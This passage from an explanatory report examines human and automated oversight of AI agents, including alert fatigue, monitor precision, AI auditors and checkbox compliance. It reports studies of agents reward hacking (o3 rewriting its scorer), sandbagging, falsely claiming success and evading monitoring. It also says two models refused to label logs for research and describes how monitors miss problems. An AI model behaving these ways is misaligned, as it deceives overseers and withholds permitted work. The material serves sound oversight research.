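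*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) found that analysts often identified true threats correctly but struggled to justify their decisions accurately from the evidence. Some of this difficulty may arise because their expertise is hard to put into words, as when a doctor senses that a patient is ill before knowing the cause. It would still be a problem for an AI overseer, because someone who correctly suspends the refund agent but can't explain what went wrong will find it hard to tell the engineers what to fix, or to decide when to restart it.

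### Repeated alerts in hospitals

Hospitals and clinics have better data on how people respond to alerts, because their software logs each response. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

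The researchers tested two explanations of alert fatigue. The first was overload, in which people have too much information and too little time or attention to pick out what matters. The second was desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert simply because they keep seeing it.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no significant difference. When the clinics introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not decline over time, although desensitisation would predict a decline.

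These figures compare different clinicians, so they don't show the same person's attention falling as alerts increase. Clinicians who receive more reminders may also have patients with more complicated needs, although the analysis adjusted for illness. And clinicians sometimes have good reason to dismiss a reminder, such as when they have already discussed a vaccine with the patient.

Other research is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. They also cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

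People who ignore alerts may not feel tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said the hospital's alerts weren't effective and explained, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". If a bank surveyed its reviewers and found little fatigue, it would still need to check whether they were reading the alerts.

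For the refund agent, these results suggest counting how many alerts a reviewer gets about each case and how many repeat an issue the reviewer has already settled. If the monitor flags the same refund on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the second and third alerts give the reviewer more work but no new information.

### Why rare problems produce mostly false alarms

A monitor can be quite accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because it reads far more harmless sessions than harmful ones. Three numbers determine how many of its alerts are real:

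- *b*, the base rate: the share of all sessions that contain a real problem
- *s*: the share of those problems that the monitor catches
- *f*, the false-alarm rate: the share of harmless sessions that it flags

If the monitor reads N sessions, N × b contain a problem, and it flags N × b × s of them. The other N × (1 − b) sessions are harmless, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem, so we divide the true alerts by all the alerts. N cancels out, which leaves

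precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

Suppose the bank's monitor checks 100,000 sessions, and 0.1% of them, or 100, contain a real problem. The monitor catches 95% of problems and wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions. It raises 95 true alerts and 1,998 false ones, so its precision is about 4.5%. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing all 2,093 would take about 523 hours, or 65 eight-hour shifts.

Catching all 100 problems would raise precision only slightly, to 4.8%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. There would then be about 100 false alerts beside the 95 true ones, and the review would take 49 hours.

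The base rate matters as much as the false-alarm rate, but companies often don't know what their base rate is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. If 2% of the bank's sessions had a problem, the original monitor would raise 1,900 true alerts and 1,960 false ones. About half the alerts would be real, but reviewing them all would take 965 hours, so higher precision doesn't always mean less work.

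Low precision also makes each real problem harder to recognise. At 4.5% precision, about one alert in 22 is a real problem, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as they did in Wolfe's image searches. If the bank's reviewers wrongly dismissed 20% of true alerts, the bank would act on 76 of the 100 problems, even though its monitor had caught 95.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this trade-off in a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may carry out an action. The classifier's first stage, a quick filter, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding a second stage, in which the model reasons about each flagged action before deciding, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised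 the share of missed actions to 17%.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the actions flagged by the first stage alone would be dangerous, compared with about 17% of those flagged by the two stages together. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real dangerous actions. The classifier blocks actions without asking a reviewer, and a false alarm usually just makes the agent try another way. The difference between false alarm rates of 8.5% and 0.4% would matter much more if a person had to read every flag.

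### AI models as auditors of other agents

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well AI models detect misbehaviour in agents' transcripts. Their main data were logs of advanced models working on test tasks, collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. People had reviewed some of these logs and labelled the misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson also used a second set of transcripts, which showed risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

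The tests covered two types of misbehaviour: reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to get a good score, and sandbagging, which is deliberately performing badly to hide an ability. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

In one case, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program to solve a contest problem. It found that it could change the function that scored its work, and made the function pass every answer. All the auditors recognised this as reward hacking, though it was easier to recognise because o3 had described in its reasoning what it was doing. The sandbagging examples were mostly artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage a task and then removed the instruction from its reasoning, so the 80% may not apply to a model that sandbags without instructions.

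The more sensitive the auditors were to problems, the more false alarms they raised. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. Precision would be lower where misbehaviour is rarer. In the bank's 100,000 sessions, an auditor that caught 98% of problems with a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise 98 true alerts and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 50 would be real, and reviewing them all would take almost 1,300 hours.

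Hall and Thompson conclude that current models are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, but look extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The same arithmetic explains why. If q is the share of all sessions that the auditor flags, then

b = (q − f) / (s − f).

The bank's first monitor flags 2.093% of sessions. With s at 95% and f at 2%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.1% without anyone reading the 2,093 transcripts. But the method works much better for common problems than for rare ones, because for rare ones the bank has to know f very precisely. If it believed f was 1.9% when it was 2%, it would estimate a base rate of 0.21%, about twice the true figure.

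An auditor may also mistake an agent's confidence for success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that claimed to have finished a task when they hadn't. One airline agent told a customer it had refunded $686, but the database contained no refund. Advani asked five language models to find such false claims in 295 customer-service transcripts. The models tended to believe agents that ended with confident language, and did only a little better than chance. Simple statistical classifiers trained on labelled examples found four to eight times as many false claims while flagging the same share of transcripts.

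This comparison is useful to a bank with a fixed number of reviewers because it holds the number of alerts constant. The reviewers would do the same amount of work and see several times as many real failures. But the classifiers need labelled examples, so someone has to find and label enough failures first.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask users for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says users approve 97% of these requests, up from the 93% the company reported earlier in the year. Anthropic thinks many users are approving by reflex.

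The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. A company also has to know which requests they should have rejected. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous, a user who reads them all carefully approves 99.5%, and a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A user who approves all five dangerous requests but rejects 30 harmless ones approves 97%.

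Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they do think about some of its questions. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and they have less reason to have preferences about a routine command. The difference in rejection rates between plans and commands could therefore come from the type of question as well as from fatigue.

Anthropic also reports better evidence from an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

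The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers had rejected only six of the commands it let through, so adding their reviews to the classifier would have raised that figure by less than one percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake, so people protecting their own files might do better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. But most testers who saw the command early in the session also missed it, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

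Mitchell and colleagues suggest that another part of the explanation is how much a user has to keep in mind. To judge a request properly, they must remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, while also thinking about their own work. Current interfaces don't support this well. A user may see a command to delete a folder without a reminder of what the folder contains or the reason for deleting it.

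By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users resemble SOC analysts who suppress a whole class of alerts.

### When escalating more makes a system less safe

If attention declines with each request, asking a person to review more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. A software guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions below a threshold and escalates the rest to a reviewer, whose reliability depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

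r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r is the probability that they catch a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, r falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 80% at the 35th and 20% at the 65th, and then stays at 20%.

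Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, of which 83 were risky enough to need a person's approval or a block. With a capacity of 25, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, escalating every action let 39% through, while the best policy escalated 72% of actions and let 22% through.

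Escalating a dangerous action always improves the chance of catching it, because even an exhausted reviewer has a 20% chance of doing so. But once the reviewer is past capacity, each escalation also makes them less reliable on every later action, until their chance of catching a dangerous one falls to 20%. A guard with a useful risk score escalates the most suspicious actions first. As it lowers its threshold, it escalates more harmless actions, and eventually the harm to later reviews outweighs the benefit of the few extra dangerous actions the reviewer catches.

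Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Turan also chose the capacity, the rate of decline and the 20% floor, and says that the result follows from these choices. The model does not include recovery, so a break or a night's sleep does not reduce the reviewer's fatigue.

Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, gives some support for a decline, but its testers began at about 17%, far below the perfect reliability that Turan assumes for a fresh reviewer. The clinic data fit less well, because clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. A bank could use the model as a reason to test whether its reviewers get worse as they handle more alerts, but it can't use the 64% figure to decide how many alerts to send them.

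Reviewers may also disagree about which alerts are false. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 safe as a pragmatic one. Human reviewers with different attitudes to risk could differ in the same way, and each would then calculate a different false-alarm rate for the same monitor.

Turan limits the argument to judgements like these, which have no clear right answer or one that becomes known only late. The argument doesn't cover bank fraud, because a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent and can measure whether people or software predict them better. The model therefore applies better to the refund agent's decisions about how to treat a vulnerable customer than to its decisions about whether the bank charged someone twice.

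### Too many alerts and too few

Alert fatigue and complacency can look the same to an observer because both lead people to check less than they should. Alert fatigue develops when people see too many false alarms, whereas complacency develops when they see too few real failures.

A remedy for alert fatigue can lead people to rely too much on automation. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) discuss a submarine crew member who has to watch for cyberattacks on a network of nearly 1,000 devices while operating the combat system. Some alerts concern faults that the crew can't repair at sea, and others never clear, so the crew member learns to ignore the display. The researchers propose software that handles more of the minor alerts itself when the crew is busy, but they acknowledge that this could teach the crew member to accept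 whatever the software decides.

Claude Code's automatic mode involves a similar trade-off. It spares users a stream of approval requests, which most testers in Anthropic's experiment handled badly. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user for approval. By then the user may have paid little attention to the agent for hours, and has to judge its next action knowing little about the previous ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

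The bank would face this problem if it cut its monitor's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1%. Its reviewers would have 195 alerts to read instead of 2,093, and about half would be real, so they would have good reason to take each one seriously. But they would also have more reason to trust the monitor and less reason to check the sessions it hadn't flagged, including any with problems it had missed.

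## Checkbox auditing and automated compliance evidence

An organisation can also lose track of a risk because its compliance records show every requirement as met. Checkbox auditing confirms that a required record or procedure exists without checking whether the organisation controls the risk.

Suppose the bank's auditor wants to know whether the overseer reviews 50 paid refunds every Friday. The overseer signs a form after each Friday's review. The auditor finds 13 signed forms for the quarter and marks the requirement as met. The forms are genuine, but the overseer may have read only ten refunds a week.

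If someone had made up forms for Fridays when no review took place, that would be fraud. If the auditor had rechecked 20 of the refunds and misread one customer's account, that would be an honest error, because the auditor would at least have looked at the risk. Some forms are useful. If the Friday form includes the share of refunds that went to new accounts and how that compares with the week before, a reviewer who fills it in could discover the rise from 3% to 9%.

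The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets auditing standards for government bodies. According to GAO's *Report Content*, an accurate audit report rests on "sufficient, appropriate evidence", and its key findings can be traced to that evidence. The bank's auditor can trace the mark to 13 forms, which are good evidence that someone signed one each week but poor evidence that anyone checked 650 refunds.

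### Auditing the system of control

In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power examined how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't watch a hospital treat all its patients, so they examine the hospital's own quality controls, which Power called "the control of control". This gives the hospital a reason to build controls that are easy to audit, and auditors end up assessing those controls instead of the treatment.

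Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. One is decoupling, an idea from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, then keep those procedures separate from daily work. At the bank, the compliance team might file the Friday forms while the overseer learns about the agent by talking to fraud analysts. The overseer could be well informed, but nobody could tell from the forms.

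The other is colonisation, in which the audit changes the work itself. An overseer with half an hour on a Friday may spend it completing the form because the auditor will ask for it. Colonisation is worse for the overseer's understanding because it takes time away from reading refunds.

Power's book argues from examples and doesn't estimate how often either problem occurs. Auditing a system of control can also make sense, because nobody at the bank can recheck 160,000 actions a day. An auditor who submits an oversized test refund and sees the payment rule block it learns something about all of those actions, and much more than an auditor who only reads a description of the rule.

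### What surgical checklists achieved

Surgery provides the best-known evidence that ticking boxes can reduce harm. A surgical team goes through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist aloud, in stages before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms who the patient is and whether they have had the antibiotics they need.

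Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 on eight hospitals in eight cities that introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8% of 3,955 patients afterwards, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study compared two periods and did not assign patients at random, so other improvements at the hospitals may have contributed.

A much larger study in Ontario did not find the same benefit. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The results are still compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that many teams had probably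 not really used the checklist.

An auditor who relies only on compliance records can miss checks that were never carried out. Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision section of the surgical checklist. On average, the teams carried out four of the section's 13 items, and no team carried out all of them.

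A later trial in two Norwegian hospitals randomised the order in which surgical specialties started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can work when it prompts people to share information or do something they might have forgotten. A record that someone completed the checklist is weak evidence that either happened.

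### How software produces a green mark

Many companies now use software to collect compliance evidence. Vanta, one vendor, has more than 16,000 customers, according to Fortune (2026).

Automated compliance software typically starts with a list of requirements from a law or standard. It links each requirement to one or more controls, which are specific things the organisation does to meet it, and each control to evidence, such as a setting in another program, a log or an uploaded document. A test then compares the evidence with an expected value, and the dashboard shows a green mark if they match.

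For instance, the bank might require the refund agent to pay only authorised refunds. Its compliance team links this requirement to the payment rule that blocks refunds of $500 or more. Every night, the software reads the rule's settings and the payment log. The rule is active and no payment has reached $500, so the software marks the requirement green.

The mark is accurate, but it doesn't reflect false claims of duplicated charges, because those refunds are all below $500 too. If the bank pays 12,000 refunds a day, averaging $80, and the rise in new-account refunds from 3% to 9% consists entirely of refunds it doesn't owe, it is losing about $57,600 a day. Running the test every minute wouldn't help, because the problem arose when someone turned "authorised" into a limit on the amount, and no later step could correct it.

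Other marks on the same dashboard could be accurate and still leave out what an overseer most needs to know:

| Requirement | Evidence | Test | What a green mark leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the monitor's alerts | Names and closing times | Every alert closed within 24 hours | Whether the reviewer read the transcripts |
| Overseers know the agent's limits | Training certificates | Every certificate less than a year old | Whether the training covered the current model |
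| The bank assesses risks before each release | Uploaded risk assessments | One assessment per release | Whether the assessment includes the main risk |

Software can check every alert every night, which gives it an advantage over an auditor who examines a sample. If reviewers close 2% of alerts late, an auditor who looks at 25 alerts has about a 60% chance of seeing no late ones. Checking every alert only helps with faults that leave a trace in the records, though, and a reviewer who closes alerts unread leaves much the same record as one who reads them quickly.

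Driouich and colleagues built compliance software that can check some requirements more easily than others. The AI Act requires organisations to keep certain logs for at least six months. The software compares an organisation's stated retention period with that minimum, and it got every case right in the researchers' tests. For vaguer requirements, it searches the answers for words that suggest a gap. If an organisation claims to have a control but its notes include words such as "partially" or "roadmap", the software treats the claim as suspect.

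The researchers tested the software on 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. It scored 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported gaps that were real with the share of real gaps it found. The next-best method scored 0.53. But the experts labelled the same questionnaire items, so the score measures how well the software interprets what organisations write. The researchers note that judging some matters, such as whether an operator's interface is adequate, requires a running or tested system.

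### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is one of the first laws to require audits of AI systems. It covers software that scores or classifies job applicants. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

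The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If an employer interviews three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that people often use as a warning level. With so few applicants, this ratio means little, because one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal.

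Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still meet the audit requirement, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The audit also doesn't need to examine discrimination by age or disability, or whether the software picks people who turn out to be good at the job. But the published ratios can let applicants and researchers see a disparity that the employer might otherwise have kept private.

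Few employers have published the audit reports that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring software. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law, because some may not use such software, and the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers assess this for themselves, so an employer can decide that a recruiter's involvement puts its software outside the law, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the score.

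In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforces the law. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years, and had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies, they found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. They also tested the city's helpline, and three-quarters of their calls about hiring software did not reach the right place.

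Most of this concerns missing audits rather than superficial ones. But the complaint figures could mislead a regulator, as a green mark can mislead the bank. Two complaints in two years might mean that employers behaved well, or that applicants didn't know a machine had scored them and couldn't get through to report it.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, an organisation hires a certification body, whose auditors usually review the organisation's documents and then visit to see whether it follows them. The auditors return for shorter checks in the next two years, and the organisation needs full recertification in the third year.

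The auditors examine the management system, which includes the organisation's AI policy, division of responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and process for correcting problems. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, and the organisation must explain which it applies and why it leaves out the others. The auditors don't certify that any particular model is safe, and the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate.

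The bank's auditors might do more than check that a file exists. They might ask for the refund agent's risk assessment, interview the overseer and check that the engineers fixed the last fault they recorded. But if the bank's own risk assessment method doesn't separate bereavement cases from the rest, the bank could follow that method and still earn its certificate with an agent that gets three in four of those cases wrong. A good auditor might ask about those cases, but a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the auditor did.

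### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 a dispute arose over whether Delve, an American start-up, had helped its customers obtain worthless audit reports. Delve sold software for preparing several kinds of compliance evidence, including evidence for SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security and related controls. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, a Type II SOC 2 report confirms that particular controls worked during a set period and was never meant to guarantee security.

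On 18 March, an anonymous author accused Delve of fraud. According to Ben Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, in the business magazine Inc., the accuser alleged that the company had generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and used firms in India that approved reports without proper checks. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, describes the accuser as a former client and reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory.

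Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, that similar wording is normal because customers use the same standards, and that its pre-written board minutes and policies were only starting points for customers to edit. In the later *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik said that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered customers free repeat audits and stopped all automation that interacted with audit work. Kaushik also said that the evidence came from a cyberattack and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context.

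Neither news article establishes that Delve fabricated evidence. Sherry reports that one client, Wispr Flow, said after the post appeared that an internal audit had found gaps "between policy and implementation", but a company could have such gaps with any compliance software.

If the allegations are true, this was fraud and not just checkbox auditing. But the kind of process Delve describes could produce checkbox auditing even if everyone were honest. Suppose a customer accepts a template risk assessment without reading it, and an auditor then confirms that the customer has a risk assessment. Neither has learned anything about the customer's risks. Before such software existed, someone at the customer's company had to write the document and might have noticed a problem in the process.

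### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market ("providers") to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible automation bias.

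These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but software that the same bank uses to assess loan applicants usually would.

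Article 14 of the AI Act gives the duty concerning automation bias only to the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the provider controls only some of the causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer, here the bank, decides how many cases each person handles, how much training they get and what happens to them if they slow things down. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control.

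Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely one of notification. A provider could add a sentence about automation bias to the manual and record the requirement as met. Judging by Skitka's experiments, this would probably not help overseers notice problems that the system missed. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that companies have to keep up with it.

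Providers that want to look compliant might also warn too much. If they attach a warning to every output, loan officers might reject good recommendations. The bank would then lose business, and creditworthy applicants would not get loans.

Enforcing the duty would be hard even if its meaning were clear. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful person can also make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine the working conditions and the time stamps. If a loan officer approved 60 recommendations in ten minutes, an expert could reasonably doubt that the officer read the files. In other cases, people disagree about what the right decision was. In the hiring example with a ratio of 0.75, which comes from research Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the overseer may look at the same numbers as the provider and still judge the selection fair.

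The Act also has an exception that could exempt some systems from these duties. A provider may conclude that a system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk if, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. No authority reviews the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may still over-rely on such a system.

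EU data protection law has a less formal test for human involvement. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final loan decision depended decisively on an automated score. When it does, the process can count as an automated decision even if a person at the bank could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

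### Can an overseer become a checkbox?

A bank could document almost everything that these rules require of an overseer by filing a letter of appointment, a training certificate, a screenshot of the stop button and a log of daily sign-ins. Driouich and colleagues' software looks for gaps such as missing override powers and poorly informed operators, but it looks for them in the organisation's own answers. An overseer could have all four documents and still wrongly believe that the payment rule checks whether the bank owes the money.

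Sometimes nobody at the bank has the missing knowledge. Reed, Austria and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that regulation assumes the responsible people know the risks of their activity and can control them. With AI, the developer may know how a model tends to fail and the bank may know how it will use the model, but neither knows both. Commercial confidentiality can stop them from sharing this information. A green mark for "supplier documentation received" could then be accurate even though the documentation leaves out the failure that matters most to the bank.

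Several public bodies have had human oversight that existed mainly on paper. One example the EDPS describes is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could override them, but their managers' targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review. The scheme would have passed an audit that checked only whether a person could intervene. The EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight include authority and suitable intentions as well as information.

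In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An auditor could have ticked a box labelled "human oversight" both here and in the Robodebt case, where staff had authority but worked under the wrong incentives.

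The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. At the bank, this would mean not counting the loan officer's signature as a safeguard until there is evidence that loan officers catch bad recommendations.

These cases show that a duty to have an overseer can become a checkbox, but not how often it does. The duty can still be useful in its most basic form. If the bank has to name an overseer, its fraud analyst at least knows whom to call about the new accounts, and if it has to provide a stop button, the overseer has a way to stop the system.

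An auditor could learn more by looking at how long reviews take, how often the overseer disagrees with the software and whether those disagreements turn out to be right. Any of these figures can also become a target. If the auditor expects overseers to reject 2% of recommendations, a busy overseer can meet that figure by rejecting one in 50 at random.

An unannounced test is harder to prepare for. The auditor could choose a refund the agent paid that morning and ask the overseer to work out from the account records whether the bank owed the money. The auditor could then time how long the overseer takes to suspend a test copy of the agent.

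## Loss of skill and of knowledge about the system

An overseer could fail a test like that for several reasons. They may once have been good at judging refunds from account records, but have had little practice since the agent took over. They may have joined the bank later and never learned how. Or they may judge refunds well but not know how the agent works now, because it has changed and nobody has studied the change.

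Skill loss includes both abilities that decline and abilities that people never acquire. Missing knowledge of the current system is a separate problem, because people can lack it even when their skills are intact. Suppose the bank's engineers have a coding agent rewrite the part of the refund agent that decides what counts as proof of a duplicated charge. The new code passes its tests, and an engineer approves it after reading a summary. The refund agent now accepts screenshots, but neither the engineer nor the bank's fraud analyst knows this. The engineer could have found the change by reading the code for ten minutes, and the analyst knows that customers can fake screenshots.

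When the supplier replaced the model, an engineer knew and only had to tell the overseer, but here nobody has the information to pass on. Skilled engineers can still recover it by reading the code, although the bank may not have time for that during an incident. If the engineers could no longer read code well, they would have to rely on an AI system's description of it.

### Taking over from the machine

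In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice people need to take over from it. In Mitchell and colleagues' account of her argument, operators lose skill and awareness as the system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared when their intervention matters most. People have to step in for rare and unfamiliar events, which also demand the most skill.

If the bank suspends its refund agent, 20,000 requests a day go back to the staff. Staff who handled refunds before the bank introduced the agent may be slow at first, and those who joined later may not know what an ordinary refund looks like, because they have only seen the disputed cases that the agent escalated.

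The overseer has to judge whether the agent is wrong and, after pressing the stop button, whether the engineers have fixed it. Both judgments are harder for someone who has never processed refunds, though the overseer doesn't need to be quick at processing them.

### Learning with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with a new task. The researchers asked 52 software developers to complete two short exercises with Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. In one exercise, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Half of the developers, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could write correct code for both exercises. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without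 AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. That gap is 15% of the available points, but the paper reports 17%, which matches the average scores of 50% and 67% in a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance. All 26 people with the assistant completed both exercises, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

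The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Developers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned more as a result. An overseer needs much the same ability to recognise that something is wrong and work out why.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Four developers who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took about two and a half minutes longer. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been keener to learn.

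Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so experienced engineers can also fail to learn a new system when using AI.

The quiz came straight after the exercises, so it didn't measure what the developers would have remembered a month later. They also had instructions to work as fast as possible and no particular reason to care about Trio. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an old model by now. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss, because people using them don't have to think about what to ask, but the experiment didn't test this.

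### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

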